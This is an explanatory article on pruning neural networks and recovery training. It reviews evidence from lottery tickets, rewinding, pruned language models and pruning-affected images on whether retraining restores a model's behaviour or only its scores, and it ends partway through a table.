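# Does training after pruning restore a model's abilities or only its test scores?

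## What is recovery training, and what would count as restoring an ability?

Pruning removes part of a trained neural network to make it smaller or faster. The technique dates from the late 1980s and is now also used on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because models with billions of adjustable numbers need expensive hardware to run. Pruning usually makes a model worse, so developers often train the smaller model for a while afterwards, and its test scores rise again. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) calls this step retraining, and some papers call it healing. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the more exact name, recovery training.

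When test scores rise after recovery training, the training may have restored the original model's behaviour, or it may have fitted the smaller model to text like its training data and left the damage elsewhere unrepaired. Test scores alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

### Weights, layers and next-token prediction

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers using units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training sets the values of the weights. Many neurons side by side make up a layer, and the output of one layer is the input of the next.

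In most large language models, each layer, or block, has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward part (often called the MLP) works on each position separately. Each layer passes the next one a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers for each position. A layer adds to the numbers in this list without changing its length, so an engineer can remove a layer and the network will still run.

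Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The kettle is on the", a decent model gives "stove" a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. To train the model, a program runs it over real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, calls the first round of this training, over vast amounts of text, pretraining.

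The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For next-token prediction it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token: 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Perplexity is the same quantity averaged over a text and put back on a more readable scale. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page of documentation from the company that hosts many open models, gives the formula for a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$:

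$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Pruning papers often report it because it takes little compute to measure. But perplexity is measured on existing text, so the model predicts each token from the correct preceding words, however badly it would have continued on its own. As Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, perplexity captures the likelihood of single tokens, not whether the model's output is coherent.

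### Four kinds of pruning

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. The tables of weights keep their shape, so the model runs faster only on software or chips that can skip the zeros. Some Nvidia chips can do this when the zeros follow a regular pattern, with at most two non-zero weights in every four. The oldest rule for choosing which weights to remove is to drop the smallest ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, show the problem with this rule using a neuron with two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Suppose $w_1$ is 0.1 and $w_2$ is 0.5, but $x_1$ is typically around 100 and $x_2$ around 1. The smaller weight then contributes about 10 to the output and the larger one about 0.5, so it is better to remove the larger one. Their method, Wanda, therefore scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical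 size of its input.

The other kinds of pruning are structured, meaning they remove whole units and leave a smaller network of an ordinary shape. Width pruning narrows layers by removing neurons, attention heads or entries of the hidden state. Depth pruning removes entire layers.

Expert pruning applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer holds many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) studies two models with 128 experts in each such layer. In one of them, the router picks eight experts per token, and only about a tenth of the model's weights are used for each token. All the weights must still be held in memory, and expert pruning aims to reduce that memory use. The method REAP, from *REAP the Experts* (2025), scores an expert by the size of its output times the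 weight the router gives it, averaged over the tokens the router sends to it. REAP deletes the lowest-scoring experts, and the router then chooses among the rest.

Quantization, the other common way to compress a model, keeps all the weights and stores each of them with fewer digits.

### Score, remove, retrain

The usual procedure has the same steps whatever unit is being pruned. An engineer runs the model over a small sample of text, called the calibration set, and records what happens inside the model. The engineer uses these recordings to score the importance of each part, removes the lowest-scoring parts and trains what is left. Muralidharan and colleagues use 1,024 text samples for the scoring, and when they want a much smaller model, they repeat the steps on the retrained model.

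The best-known score for whole layers is Block Influence, which Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced. It rests on the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers: 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposed. Write $a_t$ for the hidden state of token $t$ as it enters layer $i$, and $b_t$ for the hidden state as it leaves. The layer's score is then

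$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\cos(a_t, b_t)\big], \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, here over all tokens in the calibration set, $a\cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the two lists as arrows in space. A layer that hardly turns the hidden state gets a score near zero, and the lowest-scoring layers go. One pass over the calibration text yields the scores of all layers at once. The rival method, deleting each layer in turn and measuring perplexity, takes one run per layer.

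Men and colleagues state the aim as a pruned model "as close as possible to the original model". Block Influence is only a proxy for that aim. It scores each layer separately, and *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) observes that it measures how far the hidden state turns inside the block but not how that turn affects the model's final output. The score is also an average over tokens, so it can hide a large change to a few of them. A layer that leaves 99 tokens in 100 unchanged and turns the other through a right angle scores 0.01. A layer that turns every token slightly, to a similarity of 0.95, scores 0.05. The first layer is therefore pruned before the second, although it drastically changes the few tokens that needed it. If such tokens never occur in the calibration set, its score is zero.

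The last step, training, takes the most resources. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2026) recount that researchers used to routinely retrain smaller networks after pruning. With large language models, many came to consider full retraining out of reach because it needs large amounts of data and enough memory to adjust the entire model at once. Much recent work therefore went into better scores for choosing what to prune, in the hope of avoiding retraining. Wagner and colleagues study a compromise called local reconstruction, which adjusts one small piece of the pruned network at a time, such as a layer, until its internal outputs match those of the same piece in the unpruned model.

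### What recovery training minimises

Most recovery training computes its loss on the model's final output, usually with one of three loss functions. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) presents all three in the same notation. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an answer of $L_y$ tokens, and $p_S$ the next-token probabilities of the student, the model being trained, which here is the pruned model.

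Supervised fine-tuning takes a fixed collection of prompts and example answers and makes those answers more probable:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_S(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the same loss as in pretraining, applied to chosen examples. The unpruned model isn't part of the loss, but it can still influence training if it writes the example answers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) builds its recovery data this way, discarding the answers in a public dataset and having the unpruned model answer the prompts instead.

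Distillation brings in a teacher, with probabilities $p_T$, and trains the student to match the teacher's whole spread of probabilities at every position. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part:

$$L_{\mathrm{SD}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<n},x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid y_{<n},x)\big)\right]$$

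Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the unpruned model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 8% and everything else 2%. Fine-tuning on an example that ends in "Canberra" pushes the pruned model towards 100% for "Canberra". Distillation pushes it towards the unpruned model's 90%, 8% and 2%. Muralidharan and colleagues also describe a version of distillation that adds a term to the loss for matching the unpruned model's hidden states.

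Both losses train the student on text that it did not write. In use it has to continue its own text, and an early slip puts it in a position that the training never covered, where further slips are likelier. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the answers, while the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token:

$$L_{\mathrm{OD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<n},x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid y_{<n},x)\big)\right]$$

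The only change is where $y$ comes from. *ShortOPD* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to pruning, using the unpruned model as a frozen teacher and a different measure of mismatch.

The choice of measure matters because a smaller network may be unable to match the teacher exactly. The divergence as written above makes the student cover everything the teacher might generate, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the student can then give weight to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Swapping the two distributions makes the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely continuations and lose variety. Zhang and colleagues use a measure halfway between the two.

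In principle, distillation from the unpruned model comes closest to aiming at full restoration, because its loss reaches zero only when the two models' outputs match. But the teacher can be a different model. Salim and colleagues prune models from Meta's Llama family and distil from Gemma 3 12B, a larger model from Google, so a student that matched its teacher perfectly would behave like Gemma. All three losses are also averages over the recovery data, or over its prompts, so they don't measure how the model handles inputs missing from that data. A pruned model can reach a very low loss on English mathematics problems while its Portuguese remains badly damaged.

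Developers who lack the resources to update every weight often use low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). The method freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, rank-8 adapters have 65,536 weights to train. This saves a great deal of memory but also limits the changes that training can make.

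Recovery training can also damage a model's abilities. When a neural network trains on something new, it tends to lose, often abruptly, what it learned earlier. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many purposes, so an update that improves performance on new examples may worsen it on earlier ones. If a recovered model lacks an ability that the unpruned model had, pruning may have removed it and the recovery data failed to restore it, or it may have survived pruning and been lost during recovery training.

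### An ability and its metric

An ability, such as doing arithmetic, applies to an open-ended range of inputs. A metric is a number calculated from a model's answers to one set of questions, in one format, marked by one rule. It can therefore overestimate or underestimate the ability.

In the common multiple-choice test, a program usually compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers and counts the item as correct if the right answer is the most probable. The model writes nothing, so it can pass such an item and still be unable to produce the answer when it isn't listed. Conversely, a written test can miss an ability the model has, because it also requires the model to follow instructions, keep to a format and stay coherent for several hundred tokens. Shrestha and colleagues avoid this problem with prompts like "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", checking only whether the correct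 first token of the answer is the most probable one. A failed test may thus mean that the model has lost the answer or only that the answer ranks too low to be produced.

Most pruning papers report retention as their main metric. Retention is the pruned model's score divided by the unpruned model's score on the same test. If the unpruned model scores 80 and the pruned model scores 72, retention is 90%. Because retention compares only average scores, it doesn't show whether the two models get the same questions right. It also doesn't adjust for the points that guessing would earn.

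### Three meanings of "recovered"

A paper that reports a recovered model may be making any of three claims, and they differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim is *same score*, which means that the pruned model does as well as the original on a particular test. *Same skill* means that it also does as well on new tests that call for the same skill with different wording, subject matter or format, though it may work differently from the original. *Same behaviour*, the strongest claim, means that it responds to any input as the original would, including inputs that no benchmark covers and inputs that the original gets wrong. A model that is better at arithmetic after recovery training than the original was does not meet this standard.

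In an invented example, a chain of garden shops uses a language model to price orders. The model is tested on 100 problems with the pattern "Six bags of compost at £7 and one rake at £12: what does the customer pay?", and it gets 80 right. An engineer deletes a quarter of its layers, and the score falls to 35. The engineer then trains the pruned model on 50,000 worked problems of the same pattern. It gets 80 right again, so retention is 100% and the same-score claim is true.

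A colleague now writes 100 new problems that use the same arithmetic but are about bus fares and mention the single item before the multiple one. The unpruned model gets 79 right and the recovered model gets 46. The recovered model had learned which numbers to multiply by their position in the sentence, and the new problems change those positions, so the claim that it has the same skill as the unpruned model is false.

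Then an order comes in with no price for the rake. The unpruned model used to ask for the price. The recovered model makes one up, since every problem in its recovery data had an answer. No arithmetic score on the old or new problems would have revealed this. It could have happened even if the recovered model had got 79 of the colleague's problems right, because restoring a model's skill doesn't necessarily restore its behaviour.

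Which claim matters depends on how the model will be used. The same score could be enough for a shop that only ever sends complete orders in one format. Anyone who relies on what the original model did in unusual situations needs something close to the same behaviour. Nobody can check that in full, because the possible inputs are endless, but one can compare the two models on many kinds of input, including kinds unlike the recovery data. If they agree there too, the training has achieved restoration, as far as anyone can tell. It has achieved refitting if the scores have returned only on inputs like the recovery data and behaviour elsewhere is still changed.

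## Is the retrained network the original one or a new one?

Recovery training adjusts the weights that pruning left in place, and nothing in the procedure limits how far they move. A short, gentle retraining may only repair the damage to the original network, while a long one may produce a smaller network that has learned the task again and depends little on the old weights. Researchers have studied this mostly with image classifiers, which need little enough compute to be trained many times.

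### Keeping the surviving weights

In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) set the pattern for most later work. They trained a network, deleted every connection whose weight was below a threshold, and retrained the rest. They tested this on ImageNet, over a million photographs in a thousand categories. The classifier AlexNet shrank from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and its error rate went from 42.78% to 42.77%. VGG-16 shrank from 138 million weights to 10.3 million, and its error rate fell slightly.

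Most of the reduction in AlexNet's size depended on retraining. Without it, Han and colleagues could remove about half of the network's connections before accuracy dropped. With one round of pruning and retraining, they could cut the network to a fifth of its original size, and with several rounds, to a ninth.

"Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks" advises against giving the pruned layers new random weights. It argues that the features in a trained network have adapted to one another, and that training fails to find a good solution again once some layers have been reset. On this view, the surviving weights still hold most of the old solution, and retraining makes up for what was removed. But AlexNet's original training took 75 hours, while retraining the pruned version on the same photographs took 173. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves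 the weights, started at only a hundredth of its original value. Even so, 173 hours is ample time for a network to relearn abilities instead of recovering them from the surviving weights.

### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, threw away the trained values that Han and colleagues had wanted to keep. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a network random initial weights, $\theta_0$, and save a copy of them.
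2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights. Record the survivors in a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for each weight that stays and a 0 for each that goes.
4. Set every surviving weight back to its value in $\theta_0$ and train the sparse network from there.

Repeating the cycle works better than pruning once. Frankle and Carbin typically removed a fifth of the surviving weights per round, so fifteen rounds leave about 3.5% of the weights.

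The hypothesis itself is a claim about untrained networks. Suppose that the full network, starting from $\theta_0$, reaches its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held out from training) at step $j$, with test accuracy $a$. Suppose that the masked network, starting from $m \odot \theta_0$ (the initial weights with the pruned ones set to zero), reaches its lowest validation loss at step $j'$, with test accuracy $a'$. The hypothesis states that some mask exists for which

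$$j' \le j, \qquad a' \ge a, \qquad \|m\|_0 \ll |\theta|$$

where $\|m\|_0$ counts the surviving weights and $|\theta|$ all of them. In words, a large random network already contains a much smaller one that could have trained alone, at least as fast and to at least the same accuracy. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. The hypothesis concerns accuracy and training time. It doesn't claim that the ticket, once trained, gives the same answers as the full network.

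The evidence came from small image classifiers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, tickets with 21% of the weights learned faster than the full network, and tickets with 3.6% still matched it. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random values for the surviving weights. At 21% of the weights, the true ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The mask alone could not explain this, so the initial values had to matter too. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026), a study of very small networks, also describes a ticket as a mask together with its initial values.

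Resetting the surviving weights to their initial values fails on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) did this with a pruned ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier. After retraining, it reached 73.7% accuracy on ImageNet, 2.4 points below the full network and barely better than a randomly pruned one. When they instead reset the weights to their values from about 5% of the way through training, the pruned network matched the full one. So on ImageNet the pruned network needs some early learning as well as favorable initial weights. Almost everything the network learned after that point can be discarded, except which weights to keep.

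### How far back to rewind

Rewinding, which means going back to earlier weights, began as an experiment on tickets, but it's also a way to retrain any pruned network. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) compares it with the usual method, fine-tuning, which here means continuing from the final weights at a low, fixed learning rate. In the paper's notation, $W_g$ is the weights after epoch $g$ (one pass through the training data), $T$ is the length of the original training and $t$ is the length of the retraining. The last column of the table shows the values for a ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs and retrained for 60.

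| Method | Starting weights | Learning rate | ResNet-50, 60 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Final weights, $W_T$ | Last value, held fixed | Weights from epoch 90; rate 0.0004 throughout |
| Weight rewinding | Earlier weights, $W_{T-t}$ | Original schedule from epoch $T-t$ | Weights from epoch 30; rate falls from 0.04 to 0.0004 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Final weights, $W_T$ | Original schedule from epoch $T-t$ | Weights from epoch 90; rate falls from 0.04 to 0.0004 |

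Both forms of rewinding beat fine-tuning whenever retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original training time. Learning-rate rewinding did at least as well as weight rewinding in every setting. Repeated rounds of pruning and learning-rate rewinding reduced ResNet-50 to about a sixth of its weights with no loss of accuracy. The resulting network needed 4.8 times less arithmetic than the original, while a network of the same accuracy that Renda and colleagues fine-tuned needed 1.7 times less.

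Preserving what the network had learned does not seem to be the main reason it recovers. Fine-tuning starts from the final weights and moves them least, but weight rewinding did better even though it discards most of the training. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights but moves them in steps that are at first a hundred times as large as fine-tuning's. To get the best results, Renda and colleagues retrained for the full original time after each round of pruning, and cutting a network to a sixth of its weights takes eight rounds. For ResNet-50 that is 810 epochs in all, nine times the original training, on the same photographs.

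Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, offer a reason why fine-tuning does badly over many rounds of pruning. Pruning by size works only if the network has small weights it can do without. Successful retraining changes the remaining weights so that some become small enough to remove in the next round. Fine-tuning changes them too little for that. Further pruning is therefore easier when retraining moves the weights further from their old values.

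### Training the pruned shape from scratch

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested whether the old weights were useful. They took the architectures that various pruning methods produce, replaced the weights with new random ones and trained the networks from scratch. They trained each small network either for as many epochs as the large one or, in most cases, for enough extra epochs to use the same amount of computation.

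For structured pruning, the networks trained from scratch generally matched or beat the fine-tuned ones. ResNet-34-A is a ResNet-34 with some of its filters removed (filters are roughly the equivalent of neurons in other networks). It scored 72.56% on ImageNet after fine-tuning and 73.03% when trained from scratch. With Network Slimming, a method that automatically sets how many channels each layer keeps, training from scratch on the larger budget gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning in eight of ten experiments on small images. Liu and colleagues concluded that the useful product of structured pruning is often the shape of the small network, and that the inherited weights might even trap it in a poor solution.

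With unstructured pruning, however, a ResNet-50 that had lost 60% of its convolutional weights scored 76.09% on ImageNet after fine-tuning and only 74.91% when trained from scratch, even with the larger training budget. Renda and colleagues later also found that retraining from new random weights worked poorly after unstructured pruning and much better after structured pruning. Scattered zeros seem to make a network hard to train from a random start, whereas structured pruning leaves a network of ordinary shape, which trains normally.

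Liu and colleagues also tested winning tickets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With an initial learning rate of 0.01, a VGG-16 ticket with 20% of its weights scored 92.75%, against 92.07% from a random start. With the usual rate of 0.1, both did better and scored almost the same, 93.74% and 93.72%. At least in this setting, the ticket's starting weights only compensated for the low learning rate.

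The learning rate was also the weak point of Liu and colleagues' main result. Following earlier papers, they had fine-tuned for 20 epochs at a fixed rate of 0.001. Wang, Qin and colleagues repeated the ResNet-34-A experiment with other learning-rate schedules in *Dynamical Isometry* (2021).

| ResNet-34-A on ImageNet | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned ResNet-34 | 73.31% | 73.23% |
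| Pruned shape, trained from scratch | 73.03% | 73.62% |
| Fine-tuned, 20 epochs, rate fixed at 0.001 | 72.56% | 72.91% |
| Fine-tuned, 90 epochs, rate fixed at 0.001 | not tested | 72.94% |
| Fine-tuned, 90 epochs, rate falling from 0.001 | not tested | 73.88% |
| Fine-tuned, 90 epochs, rate falling from 0.01 | not tested | 73.88% |

Seventy more epochs at the fixed learning rate added almost nothing to accuracy. Lowering the rate during training added nearly a point and put the fine-tuned network ahead of the one trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues then used CIFAR-10 to rerun the experiments of a second paper that had questioned the value of inherited weights. A better learning-rate schedule raised one pruned network's accuracy from 91.23% to 93.88%, just above the best from-scratch result of 93.72%.

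Their explanation is that pruning damages dynamical isometry, the property that small changes to a network's input come out neither much amplified nor much weakened. Training restores this property, and does so faster at a higher learning rate. This may well be part of the reason, but it doesn't account well for the ResNet-34-A result, where starting at a learning rate of 0.01 gave the same score as starting at 0.001.

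Wang and colleagues have the better case in the narrow dispute over inherited weights, which are usually worth keeping if the retraining is done well. But the advantage is small, at 0.26 points for ResNet-34-A, and it isn't universal. When they removed 90% of the filters in a ResNet-18, the smaller network scored 56.93% when trained from scratch and at most 53.55% after fine-tuning.

The correction matters less for the question of what survives pruning. In their own experiment, a network with none of the original's trained weights reached 73.62%, slightly more than the original. The fine-tuned network's 73.88% therefore can't show whether the original function survived or was lost. The fine-tuned network may still work much as the original did, while the other network reaches a similar score in a different way. Finding out requires comparing the networks' individual answers as well as their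 accuracy.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, removed 80% of a ResNet-50's weights by gradual pruning. The resulting sparse network scored 75.60% on ImageNet. They then measured how often other sparse networks assigned the same photograph to a different category than this one did.

Networks that had the same mask as the pruned network and started from early weights, as winning tickets do, scored 75.73% and disagreed with the pruned network on 9.4% of photographs. Networks with the same mask but a random start scored 71.16% and disagreed with it on 20.3%. Evci and colleagues also trained and pruned several full networks, each from its own random start. These scored 75.65%, practically the same as the first pruned network, but disagreed with it on 16.2% of photographs.

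Some disagreement is unavoidable, since randomness in training alone made the tickets disagree with one another on 8.9% of photographs. By that standard, the tickets had almost exactly relearned the pruned network's function. The independently pruned networks had learned a different one, which could not be detected from their accuracy. Retraining can therefore restore an old function even after most of the learning has been undone, but it can also produce a new function with an equal score. Evci and colleagues compared their networks with the pruned network, not the unpruned original, so their figures show how well disagreement separates an old function from a new one, but not how much pruning had already changed the original function.

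A second way to compare networks is to mix their weights. Take two networks with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, form the blend

$$W_\alpha = \alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2$$

and measure its error as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. If the blend is never noticeably worse than the two networks at the ends, they are linearly mode connected, which means roughly that they lie in the same valley of good solutions. If the error rises in between, a barrier separates them. Because a pruned weight is simply a zero, the test also works between networks with different amounts of unstructured pruning.

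Frankle and colleagues used this test to find when tickets succeed. They trained two copies of a sparse network from the same starting weights, with the training data in different orders. Very sparse networks reached full accuracy only when the two copies ended up linearly connected. In ResNet-50, this happened when the starting weights came from about 5% of the way through training or later, which is also when rewinding begins to work.

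Paul and colleagues followed networks through successive rounds of pruning. At higher levels of pruning, each network was linearly connected to the next as long as accuracy held, and the connection was lost when accuracy fell. Each retraining that restored accuracy thus returned the network to the valley it had just left. On ImageNet, however, a barrier separated the first and last networks in the series, although both had full accuracy and no barrier separated any neighbouring pair. A network can apparently drift out of its original valley over several rounds without any change in its score.

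A barrier is weaker evidence of change than disagreement is, because two networks in different valleys might still give similar answers. Networks in the same valley might also give different answers, which is why Evci and colleagues counted disagreements after finding that their tickets were linearly connected to the pruned network.

### Inherited weights in language models

With language models, the inherited weights make a much larger difference. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, pruned Meta's seven-billion-weight LLaMA2-7B into two smaller models, with 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion weights. They used 0.4 billion tokens for the pruning and 50 billion for further training with the ordinary next-token loss. Other groups had trained models of similar size from scratch on 300 billion to 3 trillion tokens.

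The most informative comparison is with INCITE-Base-3B. Xia and colleagues used its architecture as the target shape for their pruned 2.7-billion-weight model, and both models trained on the public dataset RedPajama. INCITE-Base-3B trained on 800 billion tokens and averaged 54.7 over eleven tests, while the pruned model trained on 50 billion and averaged 56.7. The pruned model also slightly outscored OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, which had trained on a trillion tokens and averaged 55.7. Xia and colleagues estimate that matching that model took about 3% of the computation. Different groups trained these models with different settings, so the comparison isn't strictly controlled, but those differences are unlikely to make up for a sixteenfold gap in data.

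The Minitron models, which Nvidia made by pruning and distillation, show savings on a similar scale. Minitron 8B doesn't fully match the 15-billion-weight model it was pruned from, but Muralidharan and colleagues report that it needed 40 times fewer training tokens than Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier Nvidia model of the same size. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes making a model family by training only the largest model from scratch and pruning the others from it. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the method to a Polish language model, cites findings that Minitron models needed less than 3% of the original pretraining data and scored up to 16% higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than models of equal size trained from scratch.

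Minitron is less clear evidence for the value of inherited weights than Sheared LLaMA, because its training also used a teacher and Sheared LLaMA's did not. Some of Minitron's saving may come from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information per token than plain text does. Distilling the same teacher into a randomly initialised network of the same shape would separate the two effects.

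In both cases the saving leaves out the compute used to train the large model. LLaMA2-7B had already trained on two trillion tokens, and the pruned models benefited from that training by inheriting its weights. With enough data, a network that starts from random weights can catch up with one that inherits trained weights, but a language model that starts from random weights would still be far behind after 50 billion tokens. The language-model results therefore don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who gave their from-scratch networks a full training budget.

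The difference in data also affects what retraining could have taught. The image classifiers went through their whole training set again, often many times, so retraining could have taught them everything again. Xia and colleagues retrained on a fortieth as many tokens as LLaMA2-7B was trained on. Any knowledge in their pruned model that those tokens didn't contain must have come from the inherited weights. A recovered language model is thus very unlikely to be an entirely new network. But retraining is also unlikely to restore anything that pruning damaged and the recovery data don't cover.

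Showing that pruning takes less training than starting from scratch also compares the pruned model with other small models, not with the original. On MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%, the original LLaMA2-7B scored 46.6% and the pruned model, with 2.7 billion weights, scored 26.4%. The small models trained from scratch scored at most 27%, so on this test the pruned model did about as well as they did but lost nearly all of the original's advantage over guessing.

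How much the pruned model inherited from the original also varied with the kind of text. Xia and colleagues estimated the loss that a 1.3-billion-weight LLaMA 2 model would have reached if trained from scratch, and compared it with the loss of their pruned model after further training. The pruned model did better than the estimate on computer code from GitHub but considerably worse on C4, a large collection of web pages. The researchers infer that pruning preserves more of a model's knowledge of narrow, predictable kinds of text than of broad, varied ones. To correct the imbalance, they repeatedly measured the loss on each kind of text during training and gave the model more of the kinds whose loss was furthest above target.

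## What can a restored average score hide?

Evci and colleagues showed that equally accurate networks can disagree on many photographs. Their counts don't show which photographs change category or whether the changes are harmful. An average score can't show this either, because gains on some items can offset losses on others, and heavy losses on a few unusual items barely change a score that counts every item equally.

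### Images that change category

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for the images that pruning affects most. They trained 30 unpruned networks and another 30 at each of four levels of pruning. For every test image they recorded the modal label of each population, meaning the category that its 30 networks chose most often. An image is a pruning identified exemplar (PIE) if the pruned and unpruned populations have different modal labels:

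$$\mathrm{PIE}_{i,t} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y^M_{i,0} \neq y^M_{i,t}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $y^M_{i,t}$ is the most common label for image $i$ among networks with a fraction $t$ of their weights removed. Comparing populations of networks filters out much of the randomness of single training runs. The definition doesn't use the true label, so the pruned networks may be the ones that classify a PIE correctly.

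These networks had no separate round of recovery training. Hooker and colleagues removed the smallest weights gradually during the original training, and the remaining weights adapted as it went on. On ImageNet, accuracy fell only slowly:

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Categories affected, of 1,000 | PIEs, of 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
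| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

A category counts as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy did. With half the weights removed, the average dropped by 0.8 points, but 170 categories were affected. Some gained relative to the average and others lost, and the losses were much larger than the gains.

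Hooker and colleagues then had 85 people describe 1,230 images without knowing which were PIEs. About 44% of the PIEs required telling similar categories apart, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, compared with 9% of the other images. Several objects appeared in 59% of PIEs and 40% of the rest. The official label was wrong, or a person could not have worked it out from the picture, in 20% of PIEs and 9% of the rest. The unpruned networks also did worse on these images, scoring 39.8% on PIEs and 76.8% on the whole test set.

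The effect is smaller than the counts suggest, at least for light pruning. Storing the weights with 16 bits instead of 32 changed accuracy by 0.03 points, yet it produced 2,019 PIEs, more than removing 30% of the weights did. About 2,000 images therefore seem to be such close calls that almost any change to the model can alter their predicted labels. Switching to 16 bits also had a statistically significant effect on 58 categories, but at the 5% significance level that Hooker and colleagues used, a thousand comparisons would yield about 50 such results by chance. The counts for 70% and 90% pruning are well above those for the switch to 16 bits.

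Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, define a forgetting event as the moment in ordinary training when a network misclassifies a training example it had previously classified correctly. The examples forgotten most often had wrong labels or uncommon, visually complicated features. The study didn't involve pruning, so its results can't show whether pruning affects the same examples.

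### Prune potential

Pruned networks may also cope worse with images unlike those they were trained on. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, tested this after thorough recovery training. They followed the procedure of Renda and colleagues, retraining for the full original time after each round of pruning. Then they measured the network's prune potential, which is the largest share of weights they could remove while keeping its error close to that of the unpruned network. In the notation used for lottery tickets, with $m$ for the mask,

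$$P(\mathcal{D}) = \max_m \left(1 - \frac{\|m\|_0}{|\theta|}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}}(m \odot \hat\theta) - \mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta) \le \delta$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the kind of image in the test, $\theta$ the original weights, $\hat\theta$ the weights after retraining and $\delta$ a margin of half a percentage point. Both networks face the same images, so harder images don't lower the prune potential by themselves. It falls only if they hurt the pruned network more than the unpruned one.

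Liebenwein and colleagues compared ordinary test images with versions that they had corrupted with noise, blur, artificial weather and similar effects. These are the results for unstructured pruning:

| Network and training data | Prune potential, ordinary images | Prune potential, corrupted images |
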